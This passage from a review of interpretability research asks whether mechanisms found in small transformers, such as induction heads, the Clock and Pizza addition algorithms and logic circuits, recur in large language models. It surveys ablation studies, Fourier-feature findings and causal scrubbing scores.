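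Another head handled lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the label depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. On such problems, the head gave about 65 per cent of its attention to lines of the correct category. If the four categories were equally common, evenly spread attention would put 25 per cent on those lines. These examples make fuzzy induction plausible, but a few selected heads cannot show how much of in-context learning works this way.

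The last of Olsson and colleagues' six arguments is an explicit extrapolation. Small and large models go through a phase change at a similar point, form induction heads, end up with similar scores and follow similar paths in a two-dimensional summary of their predictions. Olsson and colleagues ask where the mechanism would change between small and large models, if it does, and why none of the measurements show a change. They label this evidence "analogy" and warn against extrapolating over many orders of magnitude.

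"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also gives a rival explanation. Large models have more heads and could support other kinds of Q- and K-composition that small models can't. The 40-layer model has about 1.25 million pairs of heads in different layers, against 144 in the small two-layer one. If all the heads that take part in composition form during the phase change, then above some size the ones that don't perform induction might together contribute more to in-context learning than the induction heads do. Both explanations predict the same bump in the loss curve, with the same timing, and the same rise in the in-context learning score, so only ablations in large models could tell them apart.

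The similarity of the scores is weaker evidence than it appears. A two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model both predict the 500th token about 0.4 nats better than the 50th, but the large model predicts better at every position. Olsson and colleagues found that most of its advantage arises within the first ten tokens, so the score leaves out most of what the extra parameters add. The large model also has a lower loss at the 50th token, so its 0.4 nats are probably harder to obtain and may require additional mechanisms.

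### Few-shot tests in larger models

Later researchers removed induction heads from large models but mostly measured accuracy on tasks. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) ranked all heads in Llama-3-8B and in InternLM2-20B by prefix-matching score, then replaced the outputs of the top 1 or 3 per cent with averages over other text. As a control, they ablated the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

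Some of their tasks required the model to recognise an abstract pattern from examples. In the repetition task, sequences such as "X H X H" are labelled "Foo" and random letters are labelled "Bar". In the word-pair task, the label depends on unusual combinations such as a fruit followed by an animal. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with ten examples in the prompt for repetition and twenty for word pairs.

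| Model and task | Chance | Full model | Top 3% of induction heads ablated | Induction pattern blocked in those heads | Random 3% ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, repetition | 50 | 91.3 | 51.5 | 58.7 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs with four labels | 25 | 78.3 | 40.8 | 45.2 | 71.4 |
| InternLM2-20B, repetition | 50 | 88.1 | 72.5 | 61.2 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs with four labels | 25 | 77.3 | 41.3 | 37.4 | 73.1 |

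For the fifth column, Crosbie and Shutova left the heads in place but stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed earlier tokens similar to the current one. Performance fell by an amount comparable to removing the heads entirely, and in InternLM2 it fell further. This supports the view that the heads matter because of where they attend. However, in the letter tasks the researchers blocked attention to labels, line breaks and colons, which would also disable a head that read the labels for some other purpose.

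Crosbie and Shutova measured how much ten examples improved accuracy over none on standard language tasks. Ablating the 1 per cent of Llama's heads with the highest prefix-matching scores reduced this benefit by 63.8 per cent on a task of telling subjective sentences from objective ones, compared with 11.8 per cent for random heads. On a sentiment task, ablating induction heads made accuracy lower with the examples than without them. But on a hate-speech dataset, it had no more effect than ablating random heads. The researchers note that their experiments can't rule out other mechanisms.

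*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) tested one such alternative. A function vector is a vector inside the model that represents the task a prompt's examples demonstrate, such as giving the opposite of a word. When researchers extract it from the outputs of certain heads and add it to a run without useful examples, the model often performs the task anyway. To find these function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt shuffled the answers in the examples so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average over prompts with correct answers and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

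Induction heads and function-vector heads were mostly distinct in a comparison of 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven of the models, the top 2 per cent of heads by induction score had none in common with the top 2 per cent by function-vector score, and in the other five the overlap was 5 to 15 per cent. But the two scores were related. In most models, function-vector heads were at about the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked similarly high on the function-vector score. Removing induction heads may therefore also remove heads that partly carry function vectors.

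Yin and Steinhardt separated the effects of induction heads and function-vector heads by ablating each type while sparing the top heads of the other. They measured few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads this way reduced accuracy about as much as ablating random heads, while ablating function-vector heads still caused a large drop. The difference grew with model size. In the smallest model, the two types had similar effects, so extrapolating from it would have led to the wrong conclusion about the larger ones.

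Measuring loss along the context changed the result. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this measure more than removing function-vector heads, although the difference shrank as models grew. In models below 160 million parameters, removing either kind of head had little more effect than removing random heads. This fits poorly with the small-model ablations of 2022, but the results of those ablations were clearest in models without MLP layers.

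Yin and Steinhardt understate the scope of the original ablations by describing them as limited to attention-only models of one to three layers. But they are right that much of the apparent contradiction comes from the choice of measure. Olsson and colleagues made their claim about falling loss, so results on few-shot accuracy don't directly refute it, though they do refute the common reading that induction heads explain how large models learn a task from examples.

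The comparison also somewhat favours function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt selected them for their causal effect on few-shot answers (on different tasks from those in the final test), but selected induction heads for an attention pattern on random tokens. The 2021 account explains how an induction head finds its target, while a high function-vector score shows only that a head carries information about the task. Someone still has to explain how the model computes the vector and how later layers use it.

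The results also don't fully settle the disagreement with Crosbie and Shutova, who used other models and only classification tasks. In classification, the correct label is usually somewhere in the prompt, so a head that finds a similar example and copies its label can give the right answer. Their ablations also didn't spare heads with high function-vector scores, so some of the damage may have come from those heads.

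### Heads that change during training

The two types of head may also be related through training. In seven Pythia models, a family with public snapshots from throughout training, Yin and Steinhardt saw induction heads emerge at around step 1,000 of 143,000 (about 2 billion tokens) and function-vector heads at around step 16,000 (about 34 billion tokens). Many of the later function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which then declined. They saw no heads change in the opposite direction. They speculate that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism, but testing this would require preventing induction heads from forming and checking whether function-vector heads still appear. Alternatively, the heads might keep doing induction alongside other work, which would also lower their induction scores.

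In 2022, Olsson and colleagues considered their case stronger for the phase change than for the end of training, since the mechanism could change while the in-context learning score stayed constant. This caution is relevant to the Pythia models, where few-shot accuracy began to rise when the induction heads appeared but kept improving long afterwards, along with the function-vector scores.

In-context learning can disappear as training continues. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained transformers on synthetic data that a model could predict either from its context or from facts stored in its weights. The models first learned to use the context, then came to rely on the stored facts instead, even though the loss kept falling. This happened across a range of model sizes and datasets. The models of Olsson and colleagues,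 trained on ordinary text, showed no such decline in their in-context learning score, so the finding may depend on data that allow both strategies. Still, it means that one can't infer how a fully trained model works from the mechanism that first gave it an ability.

### Copying tokens and copying words

Olsson and colleagues expected the same heads to perform literal and fuzzy copying. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found that largely different heads perform the two kinds of copying. They studied four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters each and searched for heads that copy whole words instead of single tokens.

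Feucht and colleagues tested whether some induction heads copy whole words rather than single tokens. Suppose the tokeniser splits "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing". They placed the word after a string of random tokens and then repeated the string, so that "waxwing" was due next. They patched one head's output at the end of the repeated string into a run with a different first half, and measured whether this made "ax" more likely one step later, after "w". A head that copies only the next token should make "w" more likely but not "ax", so a head that makes "ax" more likely is probably carrying the whole word. They call such heads concept induction heads. These heads tend to attend to the last token of a word, while token induction heads attend to the next token to copy.

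The top heads of the two types overlapped little, and their scores didn't correlate. The researchers then ablated each type on lists of ten words that the model had to copy or convert. In Llama-2-7B, removing concept heads reduced accuracy on translation, synonyms and antonyms, but not on literal copying. Removing token heads destroyed the model's ability to copy nonsense but left the other tasks intact. The model could still copy English words after either ablation, since it could use either route. Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B behaved similarly, but the results of removing token heads were less clear in Pythia-6.9B.

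With 32 token heads removed, the models started to paraphrase. Asked to repeat a literary sentence, Llama-2-7B kept the meaning but dropped a phrase and changed the word order. Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop as a shorter, equivalent expression.

These results are better evidence for fuzzy induction in large models than the hand-picked examples of 2022, but they are also evidence against treating it as a second use of the heads that do literal copying, though some heads do both. A few of the leading concept heads in OLMo-2-7B had high token-copying scores earlier in training, so the two types of head may share part of their development, though this was less clear in Pythia.

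The narrower part of the 2022 claim has therefore survived. Heads that match and copy repeated tokens appear in multi-layer transformers from 13 million to at least 20 billion parameters, and verbatim copying depends on them. There is also good evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning in large models. The evidence doesn't establish that they contribute most of it, and Yin and Steinhardt's results on few-shot tasks suggest that they don't. Induction heads matter more than function-vector heads for falling loss, the measure Olsson and colleagues used, but this comparison doesn't show their share of the total, and other composition heads could still supply most of it.

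### Which mechanisms recur across sizes

Researchers have also checked whether whole circuits recur, not just single components such as induction heads. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, searched for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at 154 checkpoints over 300 billion tokens of training. They used four tasks with known circuits or behaviour in other models: naming the right person in a sentence like the one about Anna and Ben, choosing a pronoun by gender, completing a range of years with a later year, and making a verb agree with its subject. For each model and checkpoint, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80 per cent of the model's performance.

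The components appeared after similar amounts of training regardless of model size. In most models, induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens, and the heads that copy the correct name emerged between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the models learned the name task. Larger models didn't always learn this task faster. Models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned it fastest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion learned at a speed closer to that of the 160-million-parameter model.

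Individual heads were less stable. A head could take on a function and later lose it without hurting performance, because other heads took over. Tigges and colleagues found that the overall algorithm usually stayed the same through these changes and tended to be similar in models of very different sizes, although larger models used bigger circuits. This suggests that the algorithm is a better thing to extrapolate than a list of heads. In a larger model, some heads may still mark the repeated name and others copy the remaining one, even if the number and location of the heads are different.

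Even a head's role can change somewhat between models. Copy-suppression heads, which lower the probability of tokens that have already occurred, hurt performance in the original GPT-2 small circuit for the name task but helped in the Pythia models by suppressing the wrong name.

The choice of tasks limits how far these findings reach. Tigges and colleagues deliberately picked tasks that small models can do, and all but the weakest model ended up performing about equally well. It isn't very surprising that small and large models that are equally good at a task do it in a similar way. Small models lack most of the abilities that make frontier models interesting, so they have no circuits for those abilities to compare with the large models' circuits. All the models also belonged to one family, and the researchers didn't study the further training that turns a language model into an assistant.

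Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what justifies such inferences. A researcher studies one model with a particular architecture, starting weights and training data, but usually wants to say something about other models. In biology or psychology, a researcher would specify a population and draw a representative sample, but nobody has worked out what a representative sample of language models would be.

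"The same circuit" is also ambiguous. Head 4 in layer 3 has no special connection to head 4 in layer 3 of another model, since the numbering within a layer is arbitrary. Trott distinguishes five ways in which components can correspond:

- They may perform the same function.
- They may develop at the same point in training.
- They may occupy a similar position, such as the middle layers.
- They may have the same relations to other components.
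- They may occupy a similar region in the space of weights or activations.

A mechanism might generalise in only some of these respects, so a claim that it "exists in large models too" is incomplete until the researcher says which ones.

Trott considers induction heads promising candidates because they meet the first four criteria and matching earlier tokens is directly useful for predicting the next one. Whether they meet the fourth criterion is less certain than for the other three. Trott treats the connection to a previous-token head as part of the definition, but Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by behaviour, as did Crosbie and Shutova, who say they didn't verify the underlying circuit.

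Trott ran an empirical test on the simpler half of that circuit, the heads that attend to the previous token. He examined four sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million parameters, each trained on the same data from nine random starting points. At 16 points in training, he measured how much attention each head gave to the preceding token in ten English stories. In all four sizes, heads that specialise in this emerged at around 1,000 steps, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve based only on training time explained 95 per cent of the variation in the strongest such head's attention to the preceding token. The layers in which these heads appeared varied much more, especially between sizes.

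Still, the pattern varied systematically with size, developing earlier and more steeply in larger models and reaching a higher peak. Such a trend could help researchers predict what a larger model will contain instead of assuming that it resembles a small one. But Trott measured only where the heads attend, which he calls necessary but not sufficient for establishing what they do. His largest model is also about one-twentieth the size of Llama-3-8B, and he deliberately chose the easiest case, models that differ only in size and starting weights.

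## Addition in small single-task models and in language models, 2022 to 2025

Nearly all the models in which researchers compared induction heads were trained on ordinary text. Addition allows a broader comparison, between small transformers trained only on addition and language models that learn it from web text. Researchers know the rule for addition and can test both kinds of model on every pair of numbers up to some limit. If explanations of synthetic tasks carry over to language models at all, they have a good chance of carrying over for addition.

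### A one-layer model that adds on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers, a and b, modulo 113, which means finding the remainder when a + b is divided by 113. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 (113²) possible inputs and tested it on the rest. The model has four attention heads and an MLP layer with 512 neurons. It reads a, b and an equals sign, and predicts the answer at the equals sign.

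The model soon answered every training example correctly but did badly on unseen pairs, which means it had memorised the examples. Its accuracy on unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100 per cent only after around 10,000 passes through the training data. Power and colleagues first reported this delayed generalisation, known as grokking, in 2022.

From the trained weights, Nanda and colleagues worked out the procedure behind the correct answers. It treats numbers as positions on a circle, like the hours on a clock face. Choose a whole number k, called a frequency, and let w = 2πk/113. The embedding represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point at angle wa. The attention and MLP layers then combine the two inputs according to the identities

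cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

This amounts to adding the two angles. Going past a full turn leads back to the start, which is what addition modulo 113 requires. Finally, the model scores each possible answer c by

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. Since cos(wc) and sin(wc) don't depend on the input, fixed output weights can carry out this last step.

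One frequency alone gives a narrow margin. Take 3 + 5 modulo 7, where the answer is 1. At k = 1, the right answer scores 1, but its neighbours 0 and 2 score 0.62. At other frequencies, different answers come second:

| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 3 and 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
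| 4 and 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

With all three frequencies, the right answer scores 3 and the next-best answer scores −0.5. With 113 numbers on the circle, a single frequency barely separates the right answer, which scores 1, from the next best, which scores 0.998. The trained model relied on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Weighted equally, these would give the right answer a score of 5 and the next best about 2.6.

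Several features of the weights support this account. Nanda and colleagues used a Fourier transform to break the embedding matrix into waves. The embedding matrix used only six of 56 possible frequencies, and later parts of the model used five of those six. The matrix mapping neurons to logits consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Along these directions, cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) explained 93 to 98 per cent of the variance in the neurons' activity.

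The researchers then used ablations to test whether the model depends on these waves. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70 per cent. When the researchers removed the ten directions from the neurons' output, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from guessing uniformly among 113 answers.

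The fall in loss shows that the explanation covers what makes the model accurate, but also that it isn't perfectly faithful, since the cleaned-up version performs better than the real network. The explanation of the neurons matched the network more closely. The researchers replaced the activation of each of 433 of the 512 neurons with a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency, and the loss rose by only 3 per cent.

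Once the researchers knew the algorithm, they could look for it earlier in training. They measured how well the model did with only the five frequencies, and how much worse it did on the training examples without them. For the first 1,400 passes, the model memorised. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the circuit for adding on a circle formed, although the model still did badly on unseen pairs. The test loss dropped only afterwards, as weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed the memorised solution. An abrupt change in performance, like the one that accompanies induction heads, therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the mechanism appears abruptly. Barez and colleagues report that later researchers explained grokking as competition between a memorising and a generalising circuit, and confirmed new effects that this explanation predicted.

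Nanda and colleagues caution that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that their measures are specific to small networks trained on this one task.

### The same task, other algorithms

Other small networks add in other ways. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add modulo 59. An ordinary one-layer transformer used the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. When they changed only the attention pattern, fixing it to weight all positions equally, the network learned a different algorithm, which they call the Pizza.

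The Clock has to multiply a number that depends on a by one that depends on b. Attention can help with this, because it multiplies values by weights that themselves depend on the input. With constant attention, the network can only add the two vectors before they reach the MLP. The average of the points for a and b lies inside the circle, at

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

All pairs with the same sum therefore lie on one line through the centre, and the network has to find out which line it is, or which pair of opposite pizza slices contains the average. MLP neurons can compute absolute values, and |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, so they can double the half-angle in this expression. The score for answer c then becomes

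|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

This is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on the difference between a and b. The factor is small when the two numbers lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 average to the centre, and so do 2 and 8, so a single circle can't distinguish the two sums. Using several frequencies reduces the problem. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the factors at k = 1, 2 and 3 are 0.62, 0.22 and 0.90, so the right answer scores 1.75 and the next highest scores 0.22, a smaller margin than with the Clock. Zhong and colleagues' network answered 32.8 per cent of the problems correctly when they restricted it to one circle, and all of them with six.

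Both networks answer perfectly and arrange their number embeddings in circles, so accuracy and embeddings alone are not enough to tell their algorithms apart. The difference appears in the logits. After the researchers isolated one circle in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in the logits, compared with 75 per cent for the Clock formula.

Zhong and colleagues also trained many networks with different mixtures of constant and ordinary attention. As the share of ordinary attention increased, the learned algorithm changed from the Pizza to the Clock at a fairly definite point, which was higher for wider networks. The researchers suggest this is because the MLP gains more from extra width than attention does. Some networks seem to combine both algorithms.

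Most networks used neither the Clock nor the Pizza algorithm in a recognisable form. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks, and between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers, passed the test for circular embeddings. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a curve in three dimensions, and Zhong and colleagues didn't work out how these networks add. The test was strict and many of the networks had unusual attention, so these percentages may not apply to standard transformers. Nanda and colleagues had also found broadly consistent results when they varied the modulus and the number of layers. Still, an explanation of one small network may not hold for another, even when both learn the same task and get every answer right.

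### Fast and slow waves in GPT-2

Ordinary addition doesn't wrap around. A circle with ten positions can give the last digit of a sum, but it can't distinguish 8 from 108, so a language model also needs some way to represent size.

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), Zhou, Fu and colleagues studied GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model with 48 layers and about 1.5 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on questions asking for the sum of two numbers up to 260, until it answered 99.7 per cent of the test questions correctly. Then they multiplied the output of each attention and MLP layer by the unembedding matrix to see which answers' scores it raised. For 15 + 93, most MLP layers raised the scores of numbers near 108. Other layers raised the scores of numbers at regular intervals, such as all even numbers or all numbers ending in 8.

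A Fourier transform of these preferences showed strong waves with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, as well as much slower waves. The researchers call such sparse sets of waves Fourier features. To test what each kind of wave does, they filtered either the fast waves (periods up to about 10) or the slow ones out of the layers' outputs.

| Removed waves | Accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|
| None | 99.7 |
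| Slow waves in attention layers | 99.1 |
| Slow waves in MLP layers | 35.9 |
| Fast waves in attention layers | 78.4 |
| Fast waves in MLP layers | 98.1 |
| Slow waves in both | 5.9 |
| Fast waves in both | 27.1 |

Without slow waves in the MLP layers, the model tended to be off by 10, 50 or 100, so it got the last digit right but the size wrong. Without fast waves in the attention layers, it was usually off by less than 6. Zhou and colleagues conclude that MLP layers mainly approximate the sum, while attention layers mainly do modular addition, which determines the exact answer.

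They also trained the same architecture on addition alone, starting from random weights. This model reached 94.4 per cent accuracy but showed no Fourier features. It approximated the sum, and its wrong answers were often off by one. GPT-2-small, a much smaller model, reached 54 per cent when trained from scratch, but 100 per cent when the researchers gave it pretrained token embeddings and kept them fixed. Those embeddings already contained the Fourier features, which GPT-2 had learned from general text.

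Fine-tuning could have shaped how the model uses them, so Zhou and colleagues also examined GPT-J and Phi-2 without fine-tuning, giving each model four worked examples in the prompt. The layers' outputs contained similar waves, and most errors were multiples of 10. The researchers could see only the outputs of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose errors were all multiples of 10. Such errors are weak evidence about the mechanism, because someone who adds digit by digit and forgets to carry is also wrong by a multiple of 10.

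### A bag of heuristics or a clock

Two later studies examined overlapping sets of language models and came to different conclusions about how they add.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, all without fine-tuning. In Llama-3-8B, they found a circuit in which a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLP layers produce the answer. The circuit's faithfulness was 0.96, calculated from the logit of the correct answer relative to the highest logit, using only prompts that the model answers correctly.

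They then looked at individual neurons and found that about 200 per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough for each operation. Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. For 226 − 68 = 158, one neuron responds when the result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when one of the numbers falls in a certain range. Each neuron slightly raises the logits of the right answer and many wrong ones, but only the right answer gets support from most of the neurons. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics", as distinct from a single general algorithm or a list of memorised sums.

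An automatic procedure assigned 91 per cent of the most important neurons to at least one of the patterns the researchers had defined. It required only sufficient overlap between the prompts that activated a neuron and those that fitted the pattern, so a neuron could match despite many exceptions. Ablating all neurons of one type reduced accuracy on prompts that fitted the pattern by an average of 29 points, from 95 per cent. Accuracy on other prompts fell by less. Ablating the neurons that matched a particular prompt reduced accuracy much more than ablating the same number of other heuristic neurons. In Pythia-6.9B, the heuristics developed gradually over training, and the researchers saw no sign that they had replaced an earlier method.

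Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that there is an algorithm after all, and that it is a form of the Clock. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Accuracy was 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 per cent. To describe how the models represent a number a, they used a line and four circles:

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

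A line combined with one circle would make a helix, or spiral, and they also call the version with four circles a helix. The line represents a number's size, and the circle with T = 10 represents its last digit.

They tested this description with activation patching, running GPT-J on a problem with a different first number and then replacing the stream at that number with the helix fitted to the original number. This raised the logit of the original answer by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the actual stream, 6.13 for a standard statistical summary with as many dimensions as the helix, and 3.09 for a polynomial curve. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result. For some other tasks, such as dividing by 5 or multiplying by 1.5, the helix did worse than the statistical summary, which suggests that the models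 also represent numbers in other ways.

Kantamneni and Tegmark describe four stages of addition in GPT-J. The model represents the two addends, a and b, as helices. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move these helices to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b, and MLP layers 19 to 27 convert that helix into logits. When they replaced the inputs of the most important neurons with formulas based on the helices, the model kept about 75 per cent of the performance it had with those neurons' actual inputs.

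They could not find out how layers 14 to 18 combine the helices. They suspect the same trigonometric identities as in the one-layer model, but note that Nanda and colleagues hadn't been able to isolate this computation either. This is a serious gap, because this step is what makes the procedure a Clock. Their main evidence is that a helix for a + b appears at the last position and affects the answer. But the Pizza also produces waves in a + b, and any model that has found the sum may represent it in the same way as other numbers. The helix shows that the model has computed a + b, but several methods could have produced it. One could look for the differences that Zhong and colleagues used to distinguish the Clock from the Pizza in small networks, such as whether the logits depend on a − b.

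Much of the neuron-level evidence fits both accounts. A neuron that reads the circle with T = 10 could respond to every sum ending in 5, which would look like one of Nikankin and colleagues' heuristics. The accounts differ mainly in how the neurons work together. On the Clock account, earlier layers build one representation of the sum and later layers read the answer from it. On the heuristics account, many largely independent neurons each promote their own set of answers. Nikankin and colleagues treat the models' mistakes as a sign that they lack a robust algorithm, but a noisy implementation of an algorithm would also make mistakes, and the Pizza algorithm has predictable weak spots. Both teams based their main tests on problems the models solve, although GPT-J gets one sum in five wrong.

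The studies also disagree about attention. Zhou and colleagues attribute most of the modular addition to attention layers, while the other two teams find that attention mainly moves information and MLP layers do the arithmetic. Differences in the models or in fine-tuning may explain this. But Zhou and colleagues measured what each layer contributes to the logits, which can't distinguish a head that computes the last digit from one that passes on a digit computed earlier. Kantamneni and Tegmark found five heads of the second kind in GPT-J, which take the finished sum from MLP layers and add it to the logits.

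In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied addition in a more capable model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used attribution graphs, which show which features contributed to one output token on one prompt. They found two parallel paths, one for the approximate size of the sum and one for its last digit. For 47 + 38, for example, an estimate between 81 and 89 and a last digit of 5 leave only 85. The two paths are similar to the division between slow and fast waves in GPT-2-XL. This finding doesn't settle the dispute, because either a helix or a set of heuristics could supply both the approximate size and the last digit.

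### Logic in small and large models

In *A Implies B* (2024), a team from Purdue University and Google Research made a similar comparison for propositional logic. A typical problem gives two rules, "P or Q implies R" and "S implies T", and three facts: P is true, Q is false and S is true. The model has to determine the truth value of R by writing a short proof, which should begin by naming the relevant fact, P. If the question is about T instead, the proof should begin with S. The researchers changed the question in this way to trace how the model chooses the first token of the proof.

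The study covered Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B, with four or six solved examples in the prompt. It found four groups of attention heads in all three models. The first finds the rule that the question is about, the second moves this information to the last position, the third attends to the relevant facts, and the fourth selects the variable to name. Very little of this happens before the model reads the question, although the rules and facts come earlier in the prompt.

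In Gemma-2-9B, a circuit of 13 heads produced 94 per cent of the model's usual preference for the correct first token when all other heads received values from the altered question. Removing the third group of heads lowered this to 17 per cent, and removing any other group made the model prefer the wrong token. MLP layers contributed little, unlike in addition.

The team had expected a different result because they had also trained three-layer transformers on this task alone. These small models solved it almost perfectly, while the large ones wrote correct proofs only 70 to 86 per cent of the time. But the small models' components were harder to separate into distinct roles. They both processed the facts and wrote the proof, and part of the answer was already readable from the residual stream after the second layer. In this case, the small models would have been a poor guide to the larger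 ones.

Something other than size may explain the difference, since the small models learned only this task, whereas the large ones learned from general text and had to work out the task from examples. A three-layer model also has little room for four steps in sequence.

A similar problem affects the comparison between the two Gemma models. The larger model has additional heads that attend to the words "and" and "or", and more of its heads work in parallel. However, the researchers tested the larger model on both types of problem, while they tested the 9-billion-parameter model only on problems with "or", which it can solve without distinguishing the two words.

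### Shared representations, different procedures

The representation of numbers as points on circles carries over most clearly from the small addition models to language models. It appears in one-layer transformers and in several language models with up to 8 billion parameters, and interventions show that the models use it. Both kinds of model also use several frequencies, with each distinguishing numbers that another can't. In both, roughly, attention brings the two numbers together and MLP layers do much of the combining, although Zhou and colleagues' results fit this division less well.

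But small and large models seem to have circles for different reasons. Addition modulo 113 is circular, and since 113 is prime, every frequency places all the numbers at different points, so none has an advantage. Language models use periods that suit decimal notation, such as 2, 5 and 10, and these come from training on text. The versions of GPT-2 that Zhou and colleagues trained only on ordinary addition had no such circles, although ordinary addition is closer to what language models do than addition modulo a prime. A researcher who had trained a small model on ordinary addition might never have thought to look for a helix.

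No one has shown that a complete algorithm carries over from small models to language models. The one-layer model's procedure does not require an estimate of size, but addition in language models does, and Kantamneni and Tegmark could not identify the step that would distinguish a Clock from its alternatives. The Clock is also only one of several solutions found in small networks. For propositional logic, the order of the steps and their separation into components both differ between small and large models. The account of the one-layer model was useful mainly as a source of hypotheses. It led Kantamneni and Tegmark to look for circles in language models and to ask how those circles combine, but they had to establish the answers separately in each model.

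## How complete the explanations of small models are, 2022 to 2026

The accounts of induction and modular addition describe how small models get right answers, but they may leave out other things the models do, as Nanda and colleagues' cleaned-up addition model showed. Since 2022, researchers have measured such omissions more strictly and found that some models that looked fully explained were not.

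### Scoring the account of induction heads

*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, introduced a general test for mechanistic explanations. The test treats an explanation as a claim about which values inside a network don't matter. For example, if a head's query depends only on the current token, then everything else that feeds into the query could come from a different text. Researchers replace all the supposedly irrelevant values at once with values from another text and measure how much the loss rises.

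They report the result as the share of loss recovered:

share = (shuffled loss − loss under the hypothesis) / (shuffled loss − model loss)

The shuffled loss is the loss when the part under study runs entirely on unrelated text. A perfect explanation scores 100 per cent, and one that preserves nothing useful scores 0.

The share of loss recovered can be misleading if the shuffled loss is very high. Suppose a model sorts strings of brackets into balanced and unbalanced with a loss of 0.1. With shuffled inputs it is often confidently wrong, and its loss rises to 4. If the loss under some hypothesis is 1, the share is (4 − 1) / (4 − 0.1), or 77 per cent. But assigning each answer a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, so the predictions under this hypothesis are worse than chance.

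In *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, the Redwood team applied the test to a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. Two heads in the second layer showed the induction pattern. The team measured the loss only after tokens for which a simple induction rule predicts the next token better than bigram statistics do. The model's loss after these tokens was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the two induction heads ran on unrelated text. The scores below are therefore shares of what these two heads contribute on favourable tokens, a loss difference of 0.053, rather than shares of everything the model does.

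The first hypothesis was the simplest form of the induction mechanism, in which queries and values come only from token embeddings and keys come only from the previous-token head. The team tested each claim separately, then all of them together, and refined the hypothesis step by step.

| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All together (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest form | 51 | 79 | 90 | 35 |
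| Every first-layer head contributes, but only through its typical attention pattern | 76 | 86 | 97 | 62 |
| Queries and keys also use the last three tokens | 87 | 91 | 97 | 76 |
| Four first-layer heads run normally for queries and keys | 98 | 97 | 97 | 91 |
| For queries, three of those heads always attend to the current token; keys as in the third row | 97 | 91 | 97 | 86 |
| The previous-token head has two modes, typical and atypical | 97 | 94 | 97 | 89 |

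The simplest form recovered only 35 per cent. When the Redwood team described the experiment to some of the researchers who had worked on the 2022 induction-head paper, they guessed roughly the right range.

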